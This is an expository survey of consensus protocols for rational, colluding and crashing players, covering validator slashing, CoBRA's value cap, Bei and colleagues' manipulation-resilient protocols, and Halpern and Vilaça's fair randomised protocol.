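CoBRA tolerates up to n/3 Byzantine and n/3 rational validators together. Its guarantee is weaker than (k,t)-robustness. No rational validator profits by helping to cause a disagreement or to exclude a transaction permanently, but a validator may still gain by accepting a bribe to delay one.

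The two-thirds limit exists because a coalition that can form a quorum alone can show clients certificates that no correct validator has seen. Theorem 3.5 is meant to establish this limit, but as worded it rules out any coalition at least as large as the group of correct validators. That would include a coalition of one Byzantine and one rational validator out of four, which CoBRA is supposed to tolerate. The proof uses the narrower condition that the coalition is large enough to form a quorum.

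Theorem 3.7 shows that if a coalition can complete conflicting certificates and its gains are unlimited, no protocol of this kind can safely finalise every transaction before Δ* has passed, so some restriction on recent blocks is unavoidable. CoBRA lifts the cap when more than about five-sixths of the validators have signed recent blocks. This many signatures mean that more than half of the correct validators have supported the same branch, and no other branch can have the same level of support.

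To see how often this would happen, Avarikioti and colleagues examined one million consecutive blocks of Cosmos, a proof-of-stake network. More than 99% exceeded the five-sixths threshold. The longest period below it lasted 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. At the median volume of $17 million a day, Cosmos would process about $180,000 in that time, less than the smallest active validator's deposit of about $470,000. On Ethereum, average daily participation has also stayed above 99%.

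By these figures, the cap would rarely slow payments under normal conditions. But if participation stayed low for a full day and Δ* was also a day, the cap would let through only $470,000 of the usual $17 million at once, and the rest would have to wait.

The cap also requires validators to know what each transaction is worth, which is difficult when the ledger records more than its own currency. The cap cannot limit gains made outside the ledger, such as profit from betting that the currency will fall. Avarikioti and colleagues count validators who seek such gains as Byzantine, so the protocol can tolerate them only up to a third of all validators.

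A similar cap would work for the three-server system, although CoBRA is not designed for it. Server 3 can create at most two branches. If servers 1 and 2 each finalise transactions worth at most D within Δ*, server 3's operator can double-spend at most D. Signed votes would expose the operator, and a withdrawal delay above 2Δ* would leave time to confiscate its deposit.

### When the culprits vote on their own penalty

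Prompt proof and a large deposit are not enough if nobody can carry out the penalty. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) distinguish two kinds of enforcement. In algorithmic slashing, the protocol itself turns evidence into a penalty. Social slashing relies on an authority outside the protocol, such as a court, a vote among the currency's users, or an agreement to continue from a corrected copy of the ledger.

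An algorithmic penalty is a transaction, so it takes effect only when the validators finalise it. A coalition that controls which transactions become final can leave out the penalties against its members until they have withdrawn their stake. This does not require a split network, unlike the escape described by Budish and colleagues. The honest validators may see the proof of misconduct immediately and still be unable to act on it.

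Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that rational validators can find out whether enough others are willing to join such a coalition before anyone does something punishable. In their model, each validator is either honest or rational and does not know the others' types. Taking part in the coordination is an ex post Nash equilibrium, so no rational validator would regret it even after learning who else was willing. This weakens the usual case for slashing, which is that it stops such coalitions from forming because a validator who looks for accomplices by signing two conflicting blocks loses its stake if too few others join.

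If too few validators are willing to attack, nobody attacks and nobody gains anything. If enough are willing, each participant gains some positive amount ε and keeps its stake. A validator who stays honest while the others attack gains nothing, so joining is strictly better, however small ε is compared with the stake. This also holds when the protocol pays for reports of cheating, because the coalition can ensure that a member who betrays it has no net gain.

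Honest behaviour by everyone is also an equilibrium if no single validator is powerful enough to attack alone, because a rational validator gains nothing by deviating when nobody else takes part. The theorem shows that slashing does not rule out the attack, but it does not show that the attack will happen.

It also requires a larger coalition than a disagreement does. The members must be able to finalise any two conflicting blocks by themselves, so if the protocol needs n − t votes, the coalition needs at least n − t members. With ten validators and quorums of seven, that means seven members, whereas four can cause a disagreement if message delays favour them. The result is therefore compatible with the guarantees of Budish and colleagues and of CoBRA, which apply only to coalitions below two-thirds.

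In a crash-tolerant system of five servers, three colluding servers could finalise blocks alone and prevent a penalty against themselves. Crashes can let a smaller coalition prevent a penalty too, though not finalise blocks alone. In a system of three servers, for example, if server 1 has crashed, a penalty against server 3 needs server 3's own vote, unless the rules let the others exclude a proven cheater from the quorum.

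Chung and Liu-Zhang also leave out any fall in the currency's value. Such a fall could easily outweigh a small ε, since the attackers hold a large share of all staked coins and the conflicting blocks become public before the attackers can withdraw their coins. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, expected this kind of loss to deter attackers, but Budish and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that double-spending makes prices collapse.

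A shared loss also does little to deter an individual member when the coalition has members to spare, because a member who refuses to join suffers the same fall in price and gives up ε as well. But if the coalition has only as many members as it needs, any one of them can prevent the loss by refusing, so taking part would no longer be an ex post equilibrium if the fall in price were large enough.

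### What each remedy depends on

Culprits cannot vote on their own penalty if an outside authority imposes it, but that authority may still have to act before they withdraw their deposits. *Bitcoin-IPC* (2025) describes smaller proof-of-stake networks whose deposits are held on Bitcoin, so the penalty takes effect on a ledger that the accused validators do not run. Its proof that cheaters lose their deposits assumes that Byzantine validators hold at most two-thirds of the stake, and that honest validators notice the conflict and get the penalty into a Bitcoin block within limited times.

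| Remedy | Needs a known delay bound | Needs a limit on gains | Needs an outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorums whose overlap always includes a correct player | no | no | no |
| Rewards for betrayal before a decision is final | no | yes | no |
| Slashing after a disagreement | yes | yes | if the coalition can fill a quorum |
| CoBRA | yes | its cap provides one | if the coalition can fill a quorum |
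| Social slashing | if it can take only the deposit | if it can take only the deposit | yes |

For crashes, the remedy in the top row is the bound n > k + 2t. Beyond that bound, every remedy that uses money needs at least one more assumption. A court may need the fewest assumptions about the network, since it can pursue an operator after the deposit is gone and for more than the deposit was worth. But the court has to know who the operator is. An anonymous validator can hide its identity, while a company that shares servers with four others hardly can.

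## How one player can bias a decision without breaking agreement

Deposits, rewards and larger quorums are all meant to stop players who profit from a disagreement. Other players would be harmed by a disagreement but still care which value is chosen. For example, companies that jointly elect a leader for a shared system all need the same leader, but each may want to be the leader itself.

Most research on rational players assumes a synchronous network, where the n/2 limit on crashes does not apply and consensus is possible for any number of crashes t below n. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (Ghinea, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst-case number of rounds as the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1. The difficulties in this setting come from the players' preferences and remain when more players are added.

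### Hiding another player's value

In *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012) start from a standard protocol for three players, up to two of whom may crash. In each of two rounds, every player sends the others all the proposals it knows. After the second round, each player decides on the smallest proposal it has seen. Player 1 proposes 1, player 2 proposes 2 and player 3 proposes 3, and each prefers its own value. If nobody crashes, they all decide on 1.

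Player 2 can get its own value chosen if player 3 never learns of the 1. Player 2 therefore leaves the 1 out of its second-round message to player 3 and checks the messages it receives in that round. If player 2 receives a message from player 1, then player 1 survived the first round and must have sent the 1 to player 3 as well. If player 3's message contains the 1, player 3 already knows it. In both cases player 2 gives up and decides 1, as the protocol requires.

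If neither happens, player 1 has crashed and player 3 either does not know the value 1 or has crashed too. Player 2 then decides 2. If player 3 is still running, it has seen only the values 2 and 3, so it also decides 2. Player 2 never risks a disagreement and sometimes gets a better result than it would by following the protocol.

The table shows this run and three others that Bei and colleagues describe.

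| Run | Player 1 | The other players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 gains | sends the 1 to player 2 only, then crashes | player 2 hides the 1 from player 3 | both decide 2 instead of 1 |
| Player 2 is caught | sends player 3 a message in both rounds | player 2 hides the 1 from player 3 | player 3 can tell that player 2 hid it |
| Player 2 pretends to crash | sends the 1 to player 2 only, then crashes | player 2 sends nothing in the second round | both decide 2, and player 3 cannot tell |
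| Two players manipulate | completes the first round, then reaches only player 2 before crashing | players 2 and 3 hide the 1 from each other | player 2 decides 1, player 3 decides 2 |

Player 3 catches the lie in the second run because player 1's second message shows that player 1 did not crash in the first round. Player 2 must therefore have received the 1, yet player 2's message omits it. The standard protocol ignores this evidence, but a designer could have player 3 respond by preventing consensus. Hiding the 1 would then be risky for player 2, which has to send its second-round message before it knows whether player 1 has crashed.

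This kind of evidence does not help against a pretended crash, because player 3 hears nothing from player 2, just as it would if player 2 had really crashed. Player 2 still receives player 3's message and can choose its own decision to match.

In the last run, player 3 also prefers 2 to 1 and uses the same trick as player 2. Player 2 hears from player 1 in the second round, concludes that player 3 must know the 1, and decides 1. Player 3 hears nothing from player 1 and does not see the 1 in player 2's message, so it concludes that player 2 never received the 1 and decides 2. Each trick would have been safe if the other player had been honest, but together they cause a disagreement that neither player wanted.

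### Counting only the safe deviations

Bei and colleagues assign a player a utility of 0 if it crashes and a positive utility if the players reach consensus, with more for values it prefers. If consensus fails, its utility is −∞, so no gain is worth any chance of failure. Salevemula and Pai (2025), in *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games*, also assign −∞ to failure, but their task is for the nodes of a network to select a set with no two neighbours in it. Each node wants to be in the set, and the −∞ keeps it from risking an invalid result.

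The standard of success follows from these utilities. Bei and colleagues call a protocol (c,f)-resilient, or (k,t)-resilient with k for the colluders and t for the crashes, if it solves consensus and no group of up to k colluders has a deviation with both of these properties:

- The players still reach consensus under every failure pattern with at most t crashes, whatever the players' preferences are.
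- Under at least one failure pattern and one set of preferences, some colluder gets a decision it likes better.

Player 2's trick has both properties, so the standard protocol is not resilient to even one manipulator. If player 3 responded to evidence of hiding by preventing consensus, the trick would lose the first property and no longer count as a manipulation.

Despite its name, (k,t)-resilience is less demanding than the k-resilience of Abraham and colleagues, which also rules out deviations that help the deviating players under one scheduler but would be disastrous under another. Without the first property, Bei and colleagues' condition for a single manipulator would be an ex post Nash equilibrium.

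Because of the first property, a protocol can be resilient when four players may crash but not when only two may, since fewer possible crashes make more deviations safe. Suppose players 2, 4 and 5 of a group of five collude. Player 2 receives nothing from player 1 in the first round, so it knows that player 1 has crashed, and it then pretends to crash as well. In the protocol that Bei and colleagues use as an example, honest players stop sending messages to a player who seems to have crashed, so player 2 has to learn the decision from player 4 or 5. If at most two players can crash, at least one of them will survive to tell it, because player 1 has already crashed. If four can crash, players 4 and 5 might both crash, leaving player 2 unable to decide.

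### Why one player's preference must win

Besides lying about messages, a player can manipulate a decision by proposing a value that is not its favourite. Suppose players 1 and 2 both propose 2, and player 3 likes 3 best, then 1, then 2. If player 3 honestly proposes 3, everyone decides the smallest proposal, 2, which is its least favourite. By proposing 1 instead, it makes everyone decide 1. This works without any crashes, and nobody can detect it.

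The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting shows how hard it is to stop one player from biasing a decision. It applies to deterministic rules that choose an outcome from people's preferences, when at least three outcomes can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins.

A consensus protocol is such a rule once the failure pattern is fixed. Bei and colleagues therefore conclude that for each failure pattern, a (k,t)-resilient protocol with k ≥ 1 has a dictator, a player who always gets their favourite value.

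The proof treats a false proposal as safe for consensus, so it needs the usual definition of validity, which allows the decision to be any proposed value. Bei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the decision to be some player's true favourite. In the example above, the lie leads to 1, which is nobody's favourite, so it would not count as a safe deviation under their own definition.

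Under a dictatorship, nobody gains by making a false proposal. The dictator gets its favourite by telling the truth, and the other players' proposals have no effect. But with crashes, the dictator cannot be the same player under every failure pattern. If player 1 is the dictator and crashes before sending anything, the others can't know what it wanted, so another player has to take over. If we remove player 1's messages one at a time, from the run in which all arrive to the run in which none do, at some point the loss of a single message changes the dictator. The intended recipient of that message can affect who the dictator is by lying about whether it arrived.

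A dictatorship is also not t-immune if the faulty players are Byzantine. Even if a trusted mediator collected the proposals and announced player 1's, a Byzantine player 1 could reduce the others' utility by proposing a value they dislike. Bei and colleagues conclude that no (k,t)-robust protocol exists for these players, even with a mediator, when t is at least 1. The theorems on replacing a mediator assume a protocol that is robust with the mediator, so they do not apply here.

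### Colluders who want different values

A dictator that colludes with another player can also propose that player's favourite value. No protocol could prevent this, so Bei and colleagues consider only colluders who all favour the same value and propose it.

*Consensus in Equilibrium* (Afek, Harel and colleagues, 2019) does not make this assumption. In its model, no player crashes, each player receives a random input, and up to n − 1 players may collude to obtain any value they like, regardless of their inputs. A dictatorship fails in this model because a dictator in the coalition can misreport its input.

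Afek and colleagues prove that when there are two possible values, an equilibrium protocol has to decide 1 if an odd number of players have input 1, and 0 otherwise. The one honest player's input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both decisions are equally likely whatever the colluders report, provided they cannot learn this input before committing to their reports.

If four players all have input 1, the number of 1s is even and the rule gives 0, which violates validity because nobody proposed 0. With three players, the number is odd and they correctly decide 1. An equilibrium that withstands n − 1 colluders is therefore impossible when n is even. With three or more possible values, it is impossible for every n.

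### Protocols that resist colluders

The protocols of Bei and colleagues start with player 1 as dictator and replace the dictator when it crashes. The dictator sends its favourite value to everyone. In every round, the players also exchange records of which messages have arrived. If the records show that anyone missed the dictator's value, the lowest-numbered player who missed it becomes the new dictator. This gives a player who missed the message less reason to claim that it arrived, because admitting the miss may make that player the next dictator.

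Every player also checks whether honest players and at most t crashes could have produced the messages it has received. If not, it decides a special value that nobody proposed. This violates validity, so everyone gets −∞.

The check deters players from pretending to crash as long as t is at most n − 2. If t others really crash, one pretended crash brings the count to t + 1 and consensus fails. With t = n − 1, the check no longer deters them, because the count stays within the limit even if every other player goes silent.

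The second protocol handles this case by splitting the dictator's value into two parts and sending them in consecutive rounds. A player who pretends to crash may still receive the first part, but by the next round the honest players have stopped sending messages to that player. The player may then miss the second part and be unable to decide the same value as the others.

This deterministic protocol resists two colluders with up to n − 1 crashes, but three colluders can defeat it. Suppose that players 1, 2 and 4 collude and that player 1, the dictator, crashes while sending the second part of its value, so that only player 2 misses it. If player 2 admits this, it becomes the next dictator. If it then crashes too, player 3 becomes dictator and the players decide on player 3's value. Player 2 can avoid this by claiming that the second part arrived. The players then decide on player 1's value,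 which benefits player 4, who survives and wants the same value.

All three colluders are necessary. Player 2 can safely claim to have received the missing part only because it already knows its partner's value. If it were going to survive, it would be the dictator itself and would not need to lie. The third colluder is the one who gains. Bei and colleagues left open whether a different deterministic protocol could resist three or more colluders.

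A randomised version resists up to n − 1 colluders. Every message includes a fresh random number. A player who claims to have heard from player 5, for instance, must repeat the numbers that player 5 received from others in the previous round. If player 5's message never arrived, the player does not know these numbers and will very probably be caught lying. The method needs no cryptography.

Protection against manipulation makes the protocols slower. If two players crash, the first protocol can take five rounds to reach a decision, the second eight and the randomised one nine. The standard protocol for at most two crashes needs no more than three rounds.

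### When colluders can compare messages

All three protocols assume that colluders communicate only in the ordinary rounds. They need this assumption because no protocol can resist two colluders and one possible crash if the colluders can also exchange messages between rounds.

Bei and colleagues base their proof on the point at which losing one message changes the dictator. They assume player 1 is the dictator when nobody crashes, then remove its messages one at a time, starting with the last, until losing any further message would make somebody else the dictator. In the simpler of the two cases, player 1 sends only one message in its final round, to player 2.

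Suppose first that player 3 would become dictator if this message were lost. Players 1 and 2, who share a favourite value, could then collude by having player 2 claim that the message arrived whenever it is lost, so that their value wins. A resilient protocol must therefore make player 2 the new dictator when the message is lost.

But then players 2 and 3 can collude. If player 1's message reaches player 2 but not player 3, player 3 privately tells player 2 that it received nothing. Both then know that player 1 has crashed and can't contradict them. Player 2 claims that it received nothing either, becomes dictator and obtains the value that both colluders want. Without the private exchange, player 2 would not know whether player 1 was still running and about to expose the lie.

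### Why no fair protocol is an ex post equilibrium

When nobody crashes, the protocols of Bei and colleagues always choose player 1's value. Halpern and Vilaça consider this unfair and want the decision to reflect what the players prefer. They call consensus fair if a value held by c nonfaulty players out of n is chosen with probability at least c/n. They also consider every deviation, including those that might prevent consensus.

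Their Theorem 1 states that under these conditions, no protocol for fair consensus is an ex post Nash equilibrium if even one player may crash. The players care only about the outcome. As before, they want consensus, preferably on their own value.

In the proof, player i holds the value 1, everyone else holds 0, and only i can crash. Halpern and Vilaça order the possible failure patterns by how far i gets before it crashes. One pattern comes before another if i crashes in an earlier round, or in the same round after reaching only some of the players it reaches in the other pattern. Some patterns with the same crash round have no order between them, such as one in which i reaches only player 2 and one in which it reaches only player 3.

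In the lowest pattern, i crashes before sending anything, so the others see what they would have seen if i had also held 0. Validity would have required them to decide 0 in that case, so they also decide 0 here with certainty.

At the other extreme, i crashes only after the players have decided. If nobody crashed, fairness would require the players to decide 1 with probability at least 1/n. A late enough crash leaves this probability positive.

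Some pattern F* between these two extremes gives 1 a positive probability of winning, while every pattern below F* leads to 0 with certainty. In F*, player i reaches at least one player, j, in the round in which it crashes, because if it reached nobody, the pattern would be the same as one in which it crashed a round earlier after reaching everyone.

Suppose j acts as if the last message from i had never arrived. The other players then receive the messages they would have received if i had crashed without reaching j. That failure pattern is below F*, so they decide 0 with certainty. Since j holds 0, it gains by deviating because it no longer has any chance of losing. The protocol is therefore not an ex post equilibrium.

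In a small example protocol, three players, one of whom may crash, forward all proposals for two rounds. They attach random numbers to the proposals so that all survivors can make the same random choice among the proposals they have. Player 1 starts with the value 1, and the others start with 0.

| When player 1 crashes | Chance that 1 wins |
|---|---|
| before sending anything | 0 |
| in round 1, after reaching only player 2 | 1/3 |
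| in round 1, after reaching only player 3 | 1/3 |
| in round 1, after reaching both | 1/3 |
| later or never | 1/3 |

In the second row, player 3 learns player 1's value only because player 2 forwards it in round 2. If player 2 pretends that it never received the value, the players choose between two proposals, both 0. The probability that they choose player 2's value then rises from two thirds to 1.

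### Why crash tolerance does not prevent this

Crash-tolerant consensus remains possible in this network, and a lie by player j does not prevent agreement. To everyone else, the run looks like an ordinary run with one crash, so the survivors reach consensus as usual. However, crash tolerance guarantees only that they will agree on some proposed value, so j's lie can still affect which value they choose.

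The result also satisfies fairness, which protects only the values of players who do not crash. Player i has crashed and no other player holds 1, so fairness allows the players to decide 0 with certainty. A designer therefore cannot detect j's deviation by checking the outcome against the definition of fair consensus.

Bei and colleagues had already used a similar argument to prove that, if all deviations count, including unsafe ones, no protocol is (k,t)-resilient for any k and t of at least 1. Their proof relies on the existence of a dictator, so it needs at least three possible values. Theorem 1 of Halpern and Vilaça needs only two values and also covers randomised protocols, but it requires fairness.

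### Random dictators

Halpern and Vilaça object that Bei and colleagues overlooked randomised protocols when they claimed there must be a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about deterministic rules. Gibbard's later extension to rules that involve chance also permits a random dictatorship, which chooses a player at random and follows that player's preference. The three-player protocol above chooses this way, so nobody gains by making a false proposal and no single player's favourite wins every time.

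The objection does not affect the protocols of Bei and colleagues. Even their randomised protocol uses random numbers only to catch liars, and the failure pattern alone determines the dictator. Their impossibility result for colluders who can compare messages is in more doubt. The objection does not affect the proof for deterministic protocols, but Bei and colleagues state the result for randomised protocols too, and the proof begins by assuming that each failure pattern has one dictator. Halpern and Vilaça say they have not checked whether the results that depend on this claim still hold.

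### Whether players would risk consensus

The other objection is to considering only safe deviations. Halpern and Vilaça call it "unreasonably strong" to demand that consensus survive every deviation, because a player may accept a small risk of failure for a large enough gain, as in their example of a pretended crash. Zhang, Shen and Zhao also consider the requirement strong in *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022), where they study players with the same preferences in a system with omission faults.

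Bei and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a failure of consensus could bring down the whole system. Copies of a database may diverge, or two machines may simultaneously use a resource that only one should use. Players would therefore manipulate a decision only when they were sure that consensus would survive. Bei and colleagues also argue that the restriction is necessary, because no resilient protocol exists without it.

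The first argument depends on players assigning a utility of −∞ to a failure of consensus. Suppose instead that a player gains 1 from a successful manipulation and loses 1,000,000 if consensus fails. If the manipulation succeeds in 1% of runs and prevents consensus in one run in a billion, the player gains 0.01 on average and loses 0.001. The player would take that risk, and the protocols of Bei and colleagues are not designed to stop it.

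In another respect, the standard is stricter than a player's average gain would justify. A safe deviation counts against a protocol if it helps a colluder under one failure pattern, even an extremely rare one, and even if the colluder gets a worse value under all the others. A player who weighed the probabilities would not deviate this way.

The argument from necessity shows that a designer has to give something up, but the designer doesn't have to rule out risky deviations. In the impossibility proofs, player j lies exactly when the failure pattern makes lying profitable. In practice, j knows only that a message from i arrived. If i is still running, its next message may expose the lie, and the other players can then refuse to reach consensus. Halpern and Vilaça therefore allow every deviation but assume that crashes follow a probability distribution. A fair protocol can be an equilibrium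 under that assumption.

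## A fair protocol for crashes that occur at random

Halpern and Vilaça construct a fair protocol that is an equilibrium on average whenever the distribution π over contexts meets two conditions. The network is still synchronous, at most t players crash, and only one player considers deviating. The players' preferences are also unchanged.

### A simple draw and how to cheat it

The starting point is a naive protocol that is fair but not an equilibrium. In round 1, every player broadcasts its value and some random numbers. In rounds 2 to t + 1, the players forward everything new they have received. Each player then checks that it has the values of at least n − t players and that no player's message exists in two versions. If the check fails, the player refuses to decide, which rules out consensus. If it succeeds, the player adds up the random numbers, divides by the number of players whose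 values it has, uses the remainder to pick one of those players, and decides on that player's value.

When everybody obeys, the survivors hold the same messages and pick the same player, and everyone in the draw has an equal chance.

Suppose, however, that player 1 holds the value 1, all the others hold 0, and player 2 crashes in round 1 after reaching only player 1. If player 1 forwards player 2's message, the draw includes n players. If player 1 pretends to crash after round 1, nobody else learns player 2's value, and the draw includes only n − 1 players. Player 1 is still in the draw because its own value reached everyone in round 1, so its chance of winning rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

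Player 1 does not know whether player 2 has crashed in this way, so it has to go silent on the off chance. The danger, as with any pretended crash, is that t others may really crash and the survivors refuse to decide. Let β₀ be player 1's utility if its own value wins, β₁ its utility if another value wins, and β₂ its utility without consensus. Let p₁ be the probability that fewer than t players crash and one of them reaches only player 1 in round 1, and let p₂ be the probability that t others crash. Player 1's average gain from pretending to crash is at least

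(β₀ − β₁) × (1/(n − 1) − 1/n) × p₁ − (β₀ − β₂) × p₂.

With five players and utilities of 1, 0 and −10, this becomes 0.05p₁ − 11p₂. A player therefore gains by going silent if p₁ is more than 220 times p₂.

The answer depends heavily on t. Suppose that each of the other four players crashes independently with probability 0.1%, and that in 1% of crashes, the player crashes in round 1 and its message reaches only player 1. The table shows player 1's expected results over a million runs.

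| Crashes the protocol must tolerate | Runs in which silence helps | Runs in which t others crash | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 40 | 6 | −64 |
| t = 3 | 40 | 0.004 | about 2 |

A designer who raises t to tolerate more crashes thus makes cheating safer, because a pretended crash is less likely to push the total over the limit. Halpern and Vilaça say that the naive protocol fails in general for t > 2. Vilaça's *Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems* (2016) gives the range as t ≥ 2, which fits the trick better because the trick needs only one real crash and one pretended one.

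The formula may even overstate the danger to player 1. The check counts the values that have arrived, and player 1's value arrived in round 1, so the check as described would not detect that player 1 later went silent.

### Hiding the random numbers

The full protocol also lasts t + 1 rounds and ends with a random draw, but it changes what the players know during those rounds and who takes part in the draw.

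In the naive protocol, all the random numbers are public after round 1. A player can work out who is likely to win while it still has time to change the result, for instance by going silent if the likely winner holds a value the player doesn't want. The full protocol uses secret sharing to hide the numbers until the last round.

Each player picks t + 1 random numbers, one for each possible count of crashed players from 0 to t. For each number, it draws a random straight line whose height at zero equals that number. It sends player 1 the height of the line at 1, player 2 the height at 2, and so on. A player who knows only one height can't work out the number, because a line through one known point can have any height at zero, but two heights determine the line. In the last round, the players exchange all the heights they hold and recover the numbers.

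This step is why the protocol requires n > t + 1. That condition guarantees that at least two players survive, so two heights are available for every number the draw needs, and a deviating player faces at least one survivor who chose its numbers honestly. One honestly chosen number is enough, because adding a random number that nobody else knows makes the remainder of the sum random.

### Tags in place of signatures

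A player could also lie about what others sent, for example by claiming that a crashed player's message had arrived, to keep that player in the draw. Halpern and Vilaça catch such lies with random tags, like the numbers that players must repeat in the randomised protocol of Bei and colleagues.

Each tag is a number between 0 and n − 1. In round 1, there are no earlier tags to repeat, so each player sends the same extra number to everyone, and the recipients compare the numbers they received with one another.

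With five players, a liar guesses the right tag only one time in five, so lying is worse than obeying if a survivor checks the tag. The liar can then expect at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7.8. Obeying would have given it at least a 20% chance of agreement on its own value, and otherwise agreement on another value, for an expected utility of at least 0.2. The same comparison holds for any number of players and any utilities in the assumed order, because the chance of guessing a tag is never larger than the chance of winning the draw honestly.

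Along with the tags, every player sends a status report on each of the others. The report either includes the tags that prove the other player was still sending, or names the earliest round in which that player is known to have crashed and who reported it. As in the protocols of Bei and colleagues, a player refuses to decide if it detects an inconsistency, for example when

- a player whom somebody reported as crashed sends another message;
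- two players give incompatible accounts of what one told the other;
- the heights for a secret number do not lie on one line;
- more than t players appear to have crashed.

### The first round that seems free of crashes

The players still have to agree on who takes part in the draw. After the last round, each player lists, for every round, the players who seem not to have crashed by the end of that round. A round seems clean if its list matches the previous round's. Since at most t players crash over t + 1 rounds, at least one round really is free of crashes.

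In a crash-free round, every player still running tells every other what it knows about earlier crashes. From then on, all survivors have the same lists for the rounds so far, and they agree on which round is the first that seems clean. The draw includes exactly the players on the list for that round. Everyone has these players' values, because a player who failed to reach somebody in round 1 would not be on the list.

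In an example with five players and t = 2, player 5 again crashes in round 1 after reaching only player 1. In round 2, players 2, 3 and 4 report that they heard nothing from player 5. Everyone, including player 1, removes player 5 from the list for round 1. The list shrinks from five names to four, so round 1 was not clean. Nobody crashes in round 2, so the list stays the same and round 2 seems clean. Players 1 to 4 enter the draw.

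Since one player is missing, the others use the numbers they chose for the case of one crash, which lie between 0 and 3. Suppose these are 3, 1, 2 and 1. They add up to 7, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A remainder of 0 would pick player 4, the highest-numbered player left, and each higher remainder picks the next player down, so a remainder of 3 picks player 1.

Player 1 no longer has any reason to hide player 5's value, because that value is out of the draw anyway. If player 1 goes silent in round 2, the list shrinks again to players 2, 3 and 4, and player 1 loses its own place.

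| Part of the protocol | Manipulation it removes |
|---|---|
| Only players on the list for the first clean round enter the draw | Faking a crash to suppress another value while staying in the draw |
| Secret numbers, revealed in the last round | Working out the winner early and then changing the result |
| Sum of everybody's numbers | Choosing one's own number to win |
| Random choice of one player's value | Proposing a value other than one's own |
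| Random tags | Claiming to have received a message that never arrived |
| Status reports | Inventing a crash, or going silent towards some players and then resuming |
| Refusal to decide | Any lie that others are likely to notice |

The last row works as a threat, and all the other rows rely on it to some extent except the random choice of one player's value. The random choice doesn't rely on it because a player who misstates its value either loses the draw, so the lie changes nothing, or wins and gets the wrong value.

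### What the odds have to look like

Theorem 3 of Halpern and Vilaça states that this protocol is a Nash equilibrium on average if n > t + 1, the players care only about the outcome, and π satisfies uniformity and reachability. If everyone follows the protocol, it solves fair consensus even without these two properties of π, which matter only for whether a player would prefer to deviate.

A distribution over failure patterns is uniform if swapping the players' names in a pattern does not change that pattern's probability. For example, player 1 is as likely as player 4 to crash in round 2 after reaching two others, whatever values players 1 and 4 hold.

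Uniformity means that a player cannot improve its odds by changing when the draw takes place. Suppose player 1 is the only one of five players who holds the value 1. If the draw happens now, its value wins with probability 1/5. Now suppose the draw happens later, after one of the five, chosen uniformly at random, has crashed. Player 1 survives with probability 4/5, and its value then wins with probability 1/4, which again gives 1/5. In general, if M players are not known to have crashed and a of them hold a given value, an honest player expects that value to win with probability a/M, no matter when the draw takes place.

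Reachability concerns information that only one player may have. Such information creates the only remaining way a player could gain by pretending to crash. Suppose player 1 did not hear from player 5 in the last round, and perhaps nobody else noticed. If player 1 now goes silent too, the others may never learn that player 5 crashed. They would then consider the last round clean, and player 1, who was still sending in that round, would stay in the draw.

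Reachability makes it unlikely. Roughly, it requires that information held by another player, or the news that a player has fallen silent, fail to reach a survivor without player 1's help with probability at most 1/(2M). Player 1 might have noticed the silence directly, or heard of it through a chain of players who crashed one after another, so the trick works with probability at most 1/(2M) + 1/(2M) = 1/M. Even if player 1 then got its own value for certain, its total chance would be at most

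1/M + ((M − 1)/M) × ((a − 1)/(M − 1)) = a/M.

The second term covers the runs in which the others notice and player 1 drops out of the draw. The result equals what player 1 gets by obeying, so 1/(2M) is the largest value for which this argument works.

With five players who all seem to be running, the limit is 10%. With a hundred, it is 0.5%, though information can also reach a survivor by many more routes in a larger group.

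Software details, such as the order in which a player sends its messages, can determine whether a system meets this limit. Suppose player 5 sends its four messages one at a time and is equally likely to crash after sending none, one, two or three of them. Player 1 has not received its message, so M is now 4 and the limit is 12.5%. If player 5 sends in random order, the probability that only player 1 missed a message is 10%, leaving aside further crashes. If player 5 always sends to player 1 last, the probability is 25%, which exceeds the limit.

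The formal definition is stricter than this description, because it requires the bound to hold within every set of failure patterns that treats the players alike. As worded, this requirement is too strong. Among the runs in which exactly one of n players crashes before sending anything, uniformity means that each player is the one that crashes with probability 1/n, which exceeds the bound of 1/(2n). Several steps of the proof use the stricter form, so the theorem needs to state more carefully which sets the bound must hold for.

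### Machines that share a power supply

Halpern and Vilaça consider uniformity reasonable when the players run identical computers, but note that it fails if one computer is known to be less reliable. Uniformity still allows crashes to be correlated. For example, an outage may take down two players at once, provided it is equally likely to hit any pair.

In real outages, particular pairs of machines tend to fail together. Two machines in the same building share a power supply and a network connection, and their owners and competitors usually know it.

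Such knowledge can make a pretended crash profitable. Suppose that players 1 and 2 hold the value 1, players 3, 4 and 5 hold 0, and t = 3. Players 4 and 5 share a data centre that has an 80% chance of losing power in round 2. Nobody else will crash. If player 1 follows the protocol, round 1 is clean and all five players enter the draw, including the two who will probably crash afterwards. The value 1 then wins with probability 2/5.

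If player 1 pretends to crash before round 1, that round is no longer clean and the draw depends on a later one. With probability 0.8, only players 2 and 3 are left by then, and the value 1 wins with probability 1/2. Otherwise, players 2 to 5 enter the draw, and the value 1 wins with probability 1/4. Overall, it wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, which is better than 0.4. Player 1 gives up its own chance of winning the draw, but the delay raises its ally's chance by more than that.

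An outage this likely is an extreme case. At a probability of 60%, the two plans would be equally good for player 1, and below that player 1 would do better to obey. But the example shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail when outages depend on the layout of the buildings, even if no machine is itself faulty.

### Whether players would carry out the threat

A player who refuses to decide also punishes itself. Suppose player 3 notices a lie in the last round. If it refuses to decide, it gets −10 for certain. If it ignores the lie, there may be some chance that nobody else noticed and that the players still agree, which is worth at least 0. As long as player 3 believes in that chance, it does better to ignore the lie, so the threat of refusal doesn't deter a liar who expects this.

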